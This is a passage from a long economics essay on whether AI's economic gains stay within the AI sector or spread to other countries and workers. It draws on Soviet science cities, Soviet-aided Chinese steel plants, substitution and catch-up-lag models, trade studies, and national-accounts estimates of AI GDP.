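*The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) compares Soviet science cities with places that had been similar when the cities were founded and had been developing in similar ways. This comparison was possible because officials had chosen the sites largely for military and strategic reasons, with little regard for economic promise. The science cities are now more innovative and productive than their matches, have more highly skilled workers and pay them more. They kept this lead even though the Russian government massively cut its support for research after the Soviet Union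 collapsed (Schweiger et al., 2020 draft). The study rules out differences in present-day public funding as the reason, and attributes the lead to the skills that the towns had built up and the advantages that skilled people and firms gain from being near one another.

The result is good news for the towns, but it does not show that the rest of Russia learned anything from them. A town that keeps its scientists and attracts more from elsewhere can prosper while the places they leave fall behind, and a comparison of towns cannot distinguish this from a national gain. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, Schweiger and colleagues point out that favouring some places is as likely to lower a country's welfare as to raise it unless the effects outlast the policy. The effects of the science cities did outlast the policy, so a national gain is possible but not proven. Districts around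 AI companies could likewise do well for decades without their know-how spreading. Matching towns on public records may also miss things the planners knew but did not write down.

### Soviet factories in China

In the 1950s Soviet planners agreed to build copies of their own factories in China. These "156 Projects" were worth about 45 percent of China's GDP in 1949, and nearly half the investment went to steel. Each plant was to receive up-to-date machinery, blueprints and Soviet experts, who would stay three years on average and train the people who ran it. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Supervisors learned planning and quality control, including a rule that the outgoing shift must inspect the machines and hand them over in good order.

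Many projects fell behind schedule, and in 1960 China and the Soviet Union quarrelled and Moscow abruptly stopped its aid. By then some steel plants had received both machines and training, some only machines, and some neither. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the three groups for four decades, using plant reports that China's statistical office declassified for them. Before the aid arrived, the groups had been indistinguishable in their characteristics and trends, and the government had not favoured any of them with inputs or production quotas.

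For about six years, plants that received only machines did better than plants that received neither machines nor training. Their lead then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically detectable. Within 20 years, plants that also received training were about 20 percent ahead of the machines-only group in both output and productivity, and after 40 years they were about 50 percent ahead.

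The trained plants pulled ahead because they could replace the Soviet technology they had been given. During the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with foreign industry, only these plants developed new ways of making steel and installed modern machinery as the Soviet equipment wore out. After China began to open up in 1978, they needed far less Western machinery than the machines-only plants and exported more high-quality steel. Among other firms, only those that supplied or bought from a trained plant gained. Know-how also reached suppliers through trade in Lithuania and Costa Rica, and the Chinese results show that a plant must have know-how before it can pass any on.

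No plant received training without machines, so Giorcelli and Li can show that the machines produced long-run gains because of the training, but not what training would have done alone. The plants belonged to the state and, for most of the period, did not compete for customers. The groups looked alike beforehand, but the delays were not random.

*Industrial clusters in the long run*, by Heblich, Seror and colleagues, reaches a gloomier result for whole counties. Chinese counties that hosted large Soviet-aided plants were 80 percent more productive than similar counties without such plants in 1982, but 20 percent less productive by 2010. The decline reflects the poor performance of other local businesses, and Giorcelli and Li attribute it to overspecialisation. Both findings can be true, because a trained plant may improve itself and its trading partners while its county concentrates too heavily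 on one industry and develops too few others. The county result is perhaps more important for the question of enclaves, because it includes businesses that never dealt with the plant.

### What changes with AI models

Legal permission has the firmest evidence as a way of spreading knowledge, since outsiders built measurably more inventions on Bell's patents once they could use them for free. But it achieved little where newcomers could not reach customers. Hands-on training seems to matter more when the recipients start further behind. American electronics firms often managed with the transistor patents alone, whereas Chinese steelworkers with excellent machines and no teachers lost their advantage within a generation. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, the skills and management that a firm or country needs to use outside technology, but the comparison is between very different industries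 and countries, and none of the studies measured absorptive capacity directly. The evidence on the movement of people is mixed. Soviet engineers clearly carried know-how into the steel plants, and Teal and Shockley presumably did the same for their new employers, yet former Bell staff account for none of the measured gain from the decree. AI researchers who change jobs also take know-how with them.

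Bell's technology differed from AI in a basic way that weakens the comparison: it was described in patents, while AI companies keep their training methods largely as trade secrets. Engineers could read Bell's patents long before 1956, and the decree added the right to use them. A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, may still reveal little about its training or data. Others can run and adapt such a model without being able to make the next one. A decree that freed AI companies' patents would therefore achieve much less than the Bell decree did. An order to publish weights would come closer, but it would have to cover new models as they appeared. Bell's patents were still worth building on a decade after they were issued, whereas AI companies often replace their best models within months.

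The historical studies also measure mostly inventions and factory output, but much of the benefit from AI may come from people who invent nothing. An accountant can use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, without knowing how it works. The supplier repairs and improves it, so her firm need not go through the slow decay seen in steel plants that received no training. Unlike a Soviet rolling mill, the model can also explain tasks to her, which may replace some of the training that the Chinese engineers needed. In these respects AI should spread more easily than heavy industry did.

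But her firm is more exposed if the supplier leaves. When the Soviet Union withdrew in 1960, even the plants whose staff had not been trained kept their machines and went on making steel. A firm that loses access to a hosted model keeps whatever its staff have learned about organising their work around it, and may be able to use that with another supplier's model if there is one.

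## What formal models say would keep gains in or let them out

The historical cases can't settle what happens when a product can do most kinds of office work, because no mine, telephone patent or steel mill could. Economists study that question with formal models, small sets of equations that represent a whole economy. A model's conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions, but economists can use models to find which conditions would keep AI's gains inside the sector, and researchers can then try to measure those conditions.

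### How easily AI can replace other inputs

Suppose the output of an economy, Y, depends on the output of the AI sector, X, and on everything else that people, land and machines contribute, H. A standard way to combine the two is

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)H^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight of AI, and r determines how easily the economy can use one input in place of the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to everything else, the economy uses 2 percent more AI for each unit of everything else, so AI's share of spending rises. If the elasticity is 0.5, the economy uses only half a percent more, and AI's share falls.

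Translating instruction manuals has a high elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor, because AI can do the translator's job. Court cases have a low one, because a judge can still hear only so many of them, even if AI can draft a hundred briefs in the time a lawyer took to write one.

Suppose a is 0.1, H is 1, and X rises from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.1/100 + 0.9), or about 1.11. Even unlimited AI could not raise output much further, because everything else is now the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 2, r is ½ and output becomes (0.1 × 10 + 0.9)², or about 3.6. The table also shows how income divides if each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, as it would in competitive markets.

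| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | AI's share of income | AI's income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI improves (X = 1) | 1.00 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 10% | 0.16 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 53% | 1.90 | 1.71 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 10.90 | 92% | 10.00 | 0.90 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, AI becomes so plentiful that its price collapses and the sector earns almost nothing. Everyone else gets the entire gain, which is small. With an elasticity of 2, the AI sector takes more than half of all income, but everyone else earns 90 percent more than before, their best result in the table. They gain nothing only when AI can replace everything else perfectly. A large AI share of national income is therefore weak evidence on its own that the gains have stayed in an enclave.

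The example's 1.71 is the total for "everyone else", a group that includes the translator, who may lose her whole income; the judge, whose time has become more valuable; and the landlord. The example doesn't show how that total is divided among them.

The table also assumes that AI suppliers compete. With an elasticity of 0.5, the AI sector's income falls from 0.10 to 0.001 as its output grows, so a company that controlled all the AI would earn more by selling less at a higher price. Rivals would prevent this by undercutting it. Competition therefore matters a great deal even in this case, where the rest of the economy looks safest.

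Finally, the weight of AI stays at 0.1 throughout, although AI keeps learning to do new kinds of work. Models built on tasks handle this better. In the version that Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) borrows from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, output depends on the number of machines, K, the number of workers, L, and the fraction of tasks that machines do, f:

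Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

In this formula, f is also the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. As machines become able to do more tasks, f rises, and so does the growth rate.

### Machines that build machines

When f reaches 1, people have no tasks left and the formula becomes Y = K. Machines then make all the output, including more machines, so the AI sector could grow by reinvesting what it makes, without needing workers, outside suppliers or customers.

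In an invented example, an AI and robot sector starts out producing $5 billion a year in a country where everything else produces $100 billion. The sector grows 18 percent a year by building more of itself, and the rest grows 2 percent. After 25 years the sector produces about $313 billion and the rest $164 billion. The national accounts would show that output had more than quadrupled and was growing by over 12 percent a year, but people outside the sector would have had 2 percent growth all along. Irish GDP also overstates Irish incomes, though by less.

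A sector that could reproduce itself would be a more complete enclave than any in the historical record, because it would need neither buyers nor workers. A mine needs buyers for its ore, and United Fruit needed workers and built schools and hospitals to keep them. Almost none of the self-reproducing sector's gains would spread through purchases or local spending, though its owners could still choose to sell some of the output, and the state could tax it.

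But such a sector would still need land, electricity, minerals and the government's permission. If it can't do without them, the first formula applies again, with machines as X and these scarce inputs as H. At an elasticity of 0.5, growth would slow to the pace at which the scarce inputs expand, and nearly all the income would end up with the owners of the land and the power stations rather than the AI companies. Whether ordinary people received any of it would depend on who owned those inputs.

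Economists disagree about how close an economy could come to this limit. Coefficient Giving points to recent work by prominent growth economists showing that growth could speed up without bound once machines both build the next generation of machines and do the research. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) simulates the links between spending on computing power, automation and growth, and includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of installing new capital quickly. Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, and note that even this would be massive.

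### How much innovators have kept

History gives some reason to doubt that AI companies will keep most of the gains. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept about 2 percent of the value of new technology as extra profit between 1948 and 2001. Rivals imitated new products and prices fell, so buyers received most of the rest.

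The accounting firm in Accra saves $4,000 a year with an AI service. If the service costs $900 to run, the total gain is $3,100. An AI company that kept 2 percent of that gain, or $62, would charge about $960. That is close to the $1,000 in the original example and far below the $3,900 that a company without serious rivals might charge.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and a whole economy, and it includes many products that were easy to copy. A company that rents out access to a model without revealing how it works may keep more of the gains for longer. The figure also counts only the innovators' extra profit, whereas the AI sector's income in the table above includes ordinary payments for chips, electricity and staff. An AI company could therefore earn small profits while the sector as a whole, chip makers included, received a growing share of national income.

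Another limitation matters more for poor countries. Nordhaus measured how the gains from technology already in use were divided, but a country where few firms use AI has few such gains to divide.

### Why poor countries may get the gains late

Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants for economic growth in poor countries at the foundation Coefficient Giving, built the lag model behind the foundation's August 2026 estimate. In the model, set out in *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs less than the worker. The falling cost of machines of a given quality alone both makes growth accelerate in the leading economies and leaves the others a fixed number of years behind.

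Poor countries trail because their workers are cheaper and their machines are dearer once a firm has paid for credit, electricity and the managers to reorganise production. Multiplied together, these handicaps make up the country's cost disadvantage. Then

lag = years for the cost of machines to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The logarithm is the number of times the cost must halve to cancel the disadvantage. A tenfold disadvantage takes about 3.3 halvings, which at three years each makes the lag about 10 years. A hundredfold disadvantage would only double the lag, to about 20 years. If the cost of machines halved every year, the tenfold disadvantage would delay a country by just over three years, although the leading economies would also be changing faster.

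Coefficient Giving illustrates the choice with a robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the robot saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so using the robot would lose $48,000. In the formula, this 32.5-fold wage gap equals about five halvings, or 15 years. That is longer than the 10 years in the central scenario, even before counting Malawi's more expensive credit and electricity. The example is deliberately crude, and average wages in the developing world are well above $2,000, but it suggests that 10 years isn't a pessimistic choice for the poorest countries.

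In the central scenario, the leading economies automate nearly everything over 15 years and their growth rises to 18 percent a year, a figure from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China follow 10 years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

Most of this result comes from the length of the delay and the growth rate. In year 25 the lagging countries are roughly where they would otherwise have been in year 15, and ten years of growth at 18 percent multiplies income by 5.2. If growth in a highly automated economy reached only 4.5 percent, in the middle of the range that Moll and Imas favour, ten years of growth would multiply income by about 1.55. The lagging countries would then have around two-thirds of the income they could have had, which is still a very large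 loss but much smaller than the four-fifths they lose at 18 percent.

The scenario also doesn't make anyone poorer than today. Lagging countries still gain enormously over the whole period, though less than they would with a shorter delay. Coefficient Giving estimates that shortening the delay is worth $42.6 trillion in today's money for each year, more than a third of current annual world output.

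### What past technologies suggest about the lag

The choice of 10 years rests on work by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who measured how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over about two centuries. According to Coefficient Giving, they found that poor countries got the internet roughly 6 years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones 6 to 8 years after. These lags have been shrinking, but the gap in how intensively countries use a technology after it arrives has been growing.

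This is the difference between access and diffusion, and the second finding fits the model badly. If every country follows the same path a fixed number of years apart, latecomers eventually use a technology as heavily as the leaders did, but in many cases they have not. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft for Coefficient Giving, objected that poor countries have often failed to catch up, and that large parts of the world still use electricity and computers far less fully than rich countries do. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth now.

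Latham-Proença concedes that the fixed lag is probably too optimistic and that he kept it for simplicity. Soviet-built steel plants in China are another reason to doubt it. In the lag model, a machine works equally well anywhere once a firm can afford it, but the plants that received machines without training lost their lead within 20 years.

In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), firms in a country without its own AI infrastructure import AI, and the country closes its gap to the frontier at a speed that depends on trade openness, foreign investment or absorptive capacity. In the simplest process of this kind, the country closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap each year. If it closes 10 percent of the gap a year while the frontier advances by 2 percent, it settles at about 83 percent of the frontier. If the frontier advances by 18 percent, the same country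 settles at about 36 percent. Faster growth at the frontier can therefore leave a country much further behind even if its ability to learn hasn't declined.

Latham-Proença's equations leave out one reason for the lag, which is that AI is currently much better at mental than at physical work. A large part of American output comes from banking, consulting, law and software, while Mali depends more on farming and mining, so the first wave of automation could automate less of the work in Mali. He leaves this out because it changes the mix of tasks and not the cost of any one of them, and including it would complicate the model a good deal.

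The central scenario also requires robots that can do nearly all physical work, from cooking to construction, at a reasonable cost. If AI takes over only mental work, poor countries can specialise in making things, since they have many young workers. Latham-Proença accepts that his argument would then matter much less.

Even if Latham-Proença is right about the lag, the gap between leaders and followers could stay as wide as the transition made it, though in a much richer world. It could also close by itself if the boost to growth is temporary, because the followers would still be speeding up after the leaders had slowed. It could close faster if later growth comes mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free. He doubts that growth will come that way, since he expects the gains to come built into expensive machines that somebody owns. That reason is weaker for services such as accounting,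 which need no robots.

### When trade makes a country poorer

Latham-Proença leaves trade out of his model. Models that include it give conflicting results on whether trade helps or hurts countries that are slow to use AI.

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) model AI as an improvement in "robots", a kind of capital that can closely replace workers. The only basic difference between their rich and poor countries is how much output each gets from the same inputs. This gives the rich country higher wages, so it already uses more robots, and it also has more of the ordinary capital that robots work with. When robots improve, the rich country gains more. If investors can move money freely, they also shift it from the poor country to the rich one, where returns have risen, and output in the poor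 country falls for a time.

In an extended version of the model, robots replace only unskilled workers, and the country with many unskilled workers may lose permanently. The loss comes through its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. Suppose a country sells 100 shirts abroad at $10 each and spends the $1,000 on medicines. Automated factories elsewhere then push the price of a shirt down to $6, and AI makes the medicines 20 percent cheaper. The country now earns $600, which buys what $750 used to buy, so it can afford a quarter fewer medicines.

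Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, add two more threats. AI may reduce the natural resources needed for each unit of output, which would hurt countries that depend on exporting raw materials. It may also create markets in which the best producer takes nearly everything. In their summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, they compare a village cobbler with an AI company. The best cobbler can mend only a few more shoes than her rival, so both have customers, but if she could make unlimited shoes, the whole village would switch to her.

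Latham-Proença expects the opposite for some raw materials, because copper and other minerals must be mined for the new machines and the energy to run them. Both effects can occur at once, so a mineral's price depends on whether AI saves more of it in old uses than new uses require. This probably varies by mineral.

Korinek and Stiglitz also explain why losses are harder to compensate when the winners are in another country. The American government could tax AI companies to support translators who lost their jobs. But if a garment-exporting country loses its customers to an automated factory abroad, the two countries share no government that could tax the winner.

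They warn about what could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. They also note that digital platforms and better farming tools could raise small farmers' incomes, and expect services such as health care and tourism to remain hard to automate for longer.

The most detailed estimate of the effects of trade is far less dramatic. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) combine the productivity that AI adds to particular tasks with estimates of how exposed each industry is and how quickly firms in each country will adopt AI. They feed the results into a model of trade between 76 economies. In the central scenario, AI spreads about as quickly as computers and the internet did, and it adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person in the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Over ten years, that raises income by about 1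 to 10 percent.

Trade helps countries that lag in using AI because they can import goods and services that AI has made cheaper. It hurts them if they sell the same things as the countries that use AI well, because their export prices fall. Countries that rely only on other countries' gains from AI benefit moderately, and countries that specialise in the industries AI changes most have the most to lose by failing to adopt it. Many Venezuelan factories suffered in a similar way when foreign-owned rivals took their customers.

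In the model by Filippucci and colleagues, countries can also learn to use AI from their trading partners, much as suppliers in Costa Rica learned from multinationals. This considerably raises the gains of lagging countries. It is uncertain whether buying a service teaches as much as supplying a demanding customer, and the Lithuanian evidence on buyers was discouraging.

Their estimate covers mainly rich and large economies. Their figures for other countries are rougher and serve mostly to complete the model. They also assume that the share of people in work stays constant, which rules out the mass job losses that Korinek and Stiglitz worry about. A model with these features can show how trade divides moderate gains among countries whose workers are mostly skilled, but it is of little use for estimating the effects on Mali.

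All of this assumes that countries can keep trading with one another. *AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the world splits into rival blocs. Fragmentation slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs, restricting flows of technology and data, and cutting investment across borders. But countries that keep links to several blocs, which the study calls connectors, can pick up business that others lose, and may even do better than they would without fragmentation. Their gain comes partly from diverted trade, so a policy that works for a few countries in the Middle East would not work for every country at once.

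### Countries with few knowledge workers

One question for the task models is where AI would do its work. The economist Daniel Björkegren, who co-wrote the November 2026 working paper *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* with Lagakos and VanVuren, argues in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* that rich countries are at present "grafting" AI onto the jobs of people who already do knowledge work. Managers, professionals and technicians use it first for slides and emails and then for harder tasks. Fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries have such jobs, compared with 41 percent in rich countries, so there is less existing knowledge work to graft AI onto.

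Other things that AI needs are also scarcer. Many clinics, shops and schools keep no digital records, so an AI system has no data on what happens in them. And farming, the most important industry, may not be short of intelligence. Björkegren doubts that assigning millions of data scientists to small farms would raise harvests much, because other things hold farming back.

Several estimates suggest that richer countries could gain more from AI than poorer ones. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) combines scores of how much AI can affect each occupation with employment figures for 141 countries. It finds that jobs in Europe and Central Asia were 50 percent more exposed than jobs in Sub-Saharan Africa, and that countries with higher exposure also used AI more. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements,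 finds that industries with a lot of skilled labour gained most and that AI could widen income gaps between countries in the near future. *AI and the global productivity divide*, by Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about poorer countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

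These results are less independent than they look, because each depends heavily on where knowledge-intensive work takes place today. If AI created such work where none existed, they would all be wrong. They also measure different things. A job's exposure to AI may mean that AI makes the worker more productive or replaces her.

The World Bank separates the jobs AI could improve from those it could automate, and gets a more hopeful picture for poor countries. According to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026), a news agency report on the Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7 percent in rich ones. It threatens to automate 4.5 percent of jobs in developing countries and 14.2 percent in rich ones. Since fewer than 10 percent of workers in developing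 countries do skilled knowledge work, many of the jobs AI could improve must be in other kinds of work. The Bank is describing what AI could do if governments quickly provided power, internet connections and skills, not making a forecast.

Björkegren allows that a country would not need knowledge workers to benefit if AI could do whole jobs instead of helping with parts of them. A small manufacturer in Kenya, for example, could ask for a complete marketing strategy or product design, which at present would take a team of specialists that it can't hire. Full automation might then do more for less educated workers than the assistants that many people in rich countries prefer. But he adds that even automated systems will probably need supervision by experienced entrepreneurs and scientists, and among developing countries perhaps only the larger middle-income ones, such as Brazil and India, have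 enough of them.

In the first model, a higher elasticity of substitution gave the AI sector a larger share of income. But in a country with hardly any industrial designers, an AI system that can fully replace one takes little from local workers and gives local firms access to design skills they never had. Countries that sell knowledge work to foreigners may be harmed instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, thinks growth based on exporting services such as call centres and back-office legal work "is dead", though he also thinks few countries could have followed India's path anyway. IESE Insight, the magazine of a Spanish business school, however, says the trade in routine services could reverse or grow stronger, depending on how AI develops.

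A poor country can depend on work done abroad through the money its migrants send home, as well as through exports. Murugan estimates that Tajikistan's own jobs are less exposed to AI than the average country's. But remittances from Russia equal 37 percent of Tajikistan's GDP, and Russian jobs are highly exposed. Once Murugan counts those earnings, Tajikistan is more exposed than average. A country that hardly uses AI could therefore lose income to it through its migrants.

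### What would settle the disagreement

The forecasts differ widely because the models differ on a few assumptions. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, reports that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years, while Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18 percent a year. Acemoglu thinks AI can handle tasks with clear measures of success but will struggle where success is hard to define, such as in teaching a class or treating a patient. Workers would move into those hard tasks and overall productivity would barely change, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5. Korinek thinks difficulty is a matter of degree and that AI will keep learning to do harder tasks. The table lists the main assumptions and the data relevant to each.

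| Assumption in dispute | If it holds | If it fails | Data that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace most other inputs | Large gains, with a growing share for the AI sector | Small gains that go mainly to everyone else | Wages by occupation; the AI sector's share of income as AI gets cheaper |
| Robots will do most physical work | Poor countries lose their advantage in cheap labour | They can specialise in making things | The cost of robots for a given ability, and how fast it halves |
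| Latecomers follow the same path as leaders | The delay has an end | The gap may last | How many years countries trail in productive use, year by year |
| AI needs local knowledge workers | Rich countries gain most | Firms anywhere can buy the missing skills | Gains from AI in firms that employ few professionals |
| Trade passes on cheaper goods without ruining exporters | Countries gain even if they adopt AI late | Late adopters may become poorer | Export prices relative to import prices in poor countries |

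Shenk suggests watching wages to test the first assumption. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and electricians do well, AI is automating only the easy tasks. If wage gaps shrink across occupations faster than retraining could explain, it is automating hard ones too. The AI sector's share of income is a weaker test than it seems, because it could rise either because AI replaces other inputs easily or because AI has learned new tasks, and economists would have to separate the two.

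He proposes a similar test for whether firms can absorb AI. AI should spread from technology and finance into health care and other regulated industries if the obstacles are temporary, and stall there if they are not. In May 2026 he judged that the sceptics were ahead on such measures, with fewer than a tenth of firms in most American industries reporting that they used AI. But he added that early figures are weak evidence about effects that take years to appear. Moll and Imas also emphasise delay. They expect rapid progress in AI and much slower growth in output over the same years. If they are right, the models' ability will be poor evidence for either side's forecast for some time.

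The fixed lag is easier to test than most of these assumptions. If Malawi uses AI productively in 2030 about as much as the United States did in some year of the 2020s, the lag in years can be measured again in 2032. A constant lag would support Latham-Proença's simple model, and a rising one would support Andersen's objection. A falling one would mean that AI was lowering the barriers to its own use, perhaps by giving a Nigerian chemical plant advice that it can't hire engineers to provide. Counting people who have tried a chatbot would be misleading, since countries can share the same lag in access while the gap widens in the work that firms do with AI.

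## What national accounts show about the AI sector's ties to the rest of the economy

National accounts already record much of what the AI sector buys, whom it pays and what it sells, but under different categories. A server counts as investment in computers, a chatbot subscription as household spending, and a law firm's AI bill as part of the cost of legal work. No line covers the whole sector, so economists have to combine entries from many categories to measure it.

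### An island of computers

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagine all American data centres and AI laboratories on a separate island, which buys electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells AI services back. They define "AI GDP" as the island's GDP, meaning its final output minus its imports.

AI companies publish too little for a direct count, so Korinek and McKelvey started from estimates of how much electricity data centres use. From these they worked out how many hours the chips must have run, then multiplied by the cost of renting each kind of chip. That gave $219 billion of computing in 2025. Lacking better data, they assumed that half went to training and research, which they count as investment, and half to answering users' requests. They valued the answers at one and a half times the cost of the computing, to account for the value of the model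 itself.

| The island's accounts, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services | + 164.4 |
| Wages in data centres | − 0.4 |
| Electricity | − 11.9 |
| Wages for building and running the services | − 11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

The AI sector's total output is $274 billion, about the same as the revenue of American passenger airlines. At face value, the table shows an almost perfect enclave. The sector pays the rest of the economy about $23 billion, and only about 4 percent of its output goes to wages.

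The method makes the AI sector look more isolated from the rest of the economy than it is. The larger wage figure is a first guess, loosely based on consumer internet companies. The sum excludes researchers' salaries because Korinek and McKelvey wanted to count what computation produces, not what human thought produces. Chips and buildings, by far the biggest purchases, cancel out of the table because each counts both as an import and as an equal amount of investment. Much of the $250 billion therefore has to pay for equipment that other companies made. The $164 billion is not all cash, because it values free users' requests the same as paid ones. The guess about how computing is divided matters less, since AI GDP would have been about $268 billion if 70 percent had gone to users instead of half.

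### Growth of 2,600 percent a year

In dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in both 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it grew by about 2,600 percent a year, so each year's output was about 27 times the previous year's.

Most of the difference comes from prices. Korinek and McKelvey used weekly data on the cheapest model at each level of test performance on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Companies charge by the token, roughly a fragment of a word, and the price per token at a given level of performance fell by 97 percent a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the cost of an answer fell by 94 percent a year. A firm that raised its AI spending from $100 to $240 while the cost of an answer fell by 94 percent would get 40 times as many answers. The adjustment for training relies on estimates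 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

These figures depend on test scores, and a model that matches last year's best on a test may be worth less to an accountant. The price index also adds each new top tier only the month after it appears, so it tracks abilities that are no longer new. A customer who always buys the best model may see little of the 94 percent.

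Hardly any of this growth appears in American GDP. The sector is still small, and its falling prices offset most of the growth in what it produces. Statistical agencies also adjust for quality cautiously and treat price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional. When a car maker buys AI, the accounts subtract the bill from the car maker's output to avoid counting it twice, so GDP reflects the AI only through its effect on the cars. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed into final goods, growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They offer this as an upper bound and don't believe that today's figures miss that much.

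Korinek and McKelvey compare the AI sector to a country whose exports grow so fast that their price collapses and the country gains little. The rest of the economy benefits because it gets ever more AI for its money. In the models, this happens when AI is a poor substitute for other inputs. Korinek and McKelvey expect it to change if AI comes to compete on price with human workers instead of with last year's AI. Its price could then stop falling, and the sector would keep more of what it produces. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, though he did this research in his university and think-tank posts.

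### Who sells the equipment

Most of the money goes to purchases that cancel out of the island's accounts. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. Many commentators concluded that AI was holding up the whole economy.

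Some estimates of AI's contribution to GDP have left out imports. Statisticians measure GDP by adding up everything that people, companies and governments buy, including foreign goods, and then subtracting imports to leave what the country made. A $3 million rack of servers imported from Mexico adds $3 million to investment and $3 million to imports, so it leaves GDP unchanged.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) subtracted technology imports from technology investment to estimate its contribution to growth in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, technology investment seemed to add more than 1 percentage point to growth, but it added almost 0.3 after the subtraction. The corrected figures for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2. On average, technology provided about a fifth of growth, much less than consumer spending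 did. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending, after allowing for imports, added 0.73 points to annual growth of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts had reduced the contribution by 0.45 points. By the third quarter, imports of computers and chips roughly cancelled out the contribution of investment in computers and software, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

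*The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates what would have happened without the boom, which subtracting imports doesn't show. It uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra investment had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 point of that was imported equipment, assuming that 75 percent of the spending went on imports. Furman thinks the true share could be higher. The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 points. He warns that this is one model, and it leaves out any gain in productivity.

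Furman's 75 percent import share would leave $250 million of the cost of a $1 billion data centre in the United States. Estimates cited by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, imply that more would stay. They put computing equipment at 78 percent of data-centre spending and the imported share of that equipment at 70 to 90 percent. If a tenth of the remaining spending also goes on imports, as Furman assumes for construction, between $276 million and $432 million would stay in the country. CCIA was arguing against chip tariffs, so it had reason to stress imports.

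The AI spending that leaves the United States goes to a few places. About 90 percent of American high-tech equipment comes from abroad, mostly from East Asia, according to Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*. They found that Taiwan and South Korea gained more from American technology booms between 1993 and 2019 than one would expect from their overall trade with the United States. Mexico gained about as much as those two, while Canada gained only modestly. American server imports almost doubled in value from 2024 to 2025, when they came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

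Taiwan's statistics office expects the economy, helped by the AI boom, to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate in almost half a century (News.at, *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent*, 2026). A Taiwanese research institute forecasts 12.34 percent but says that AI-related suppliers are getting most of the benefit (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026).

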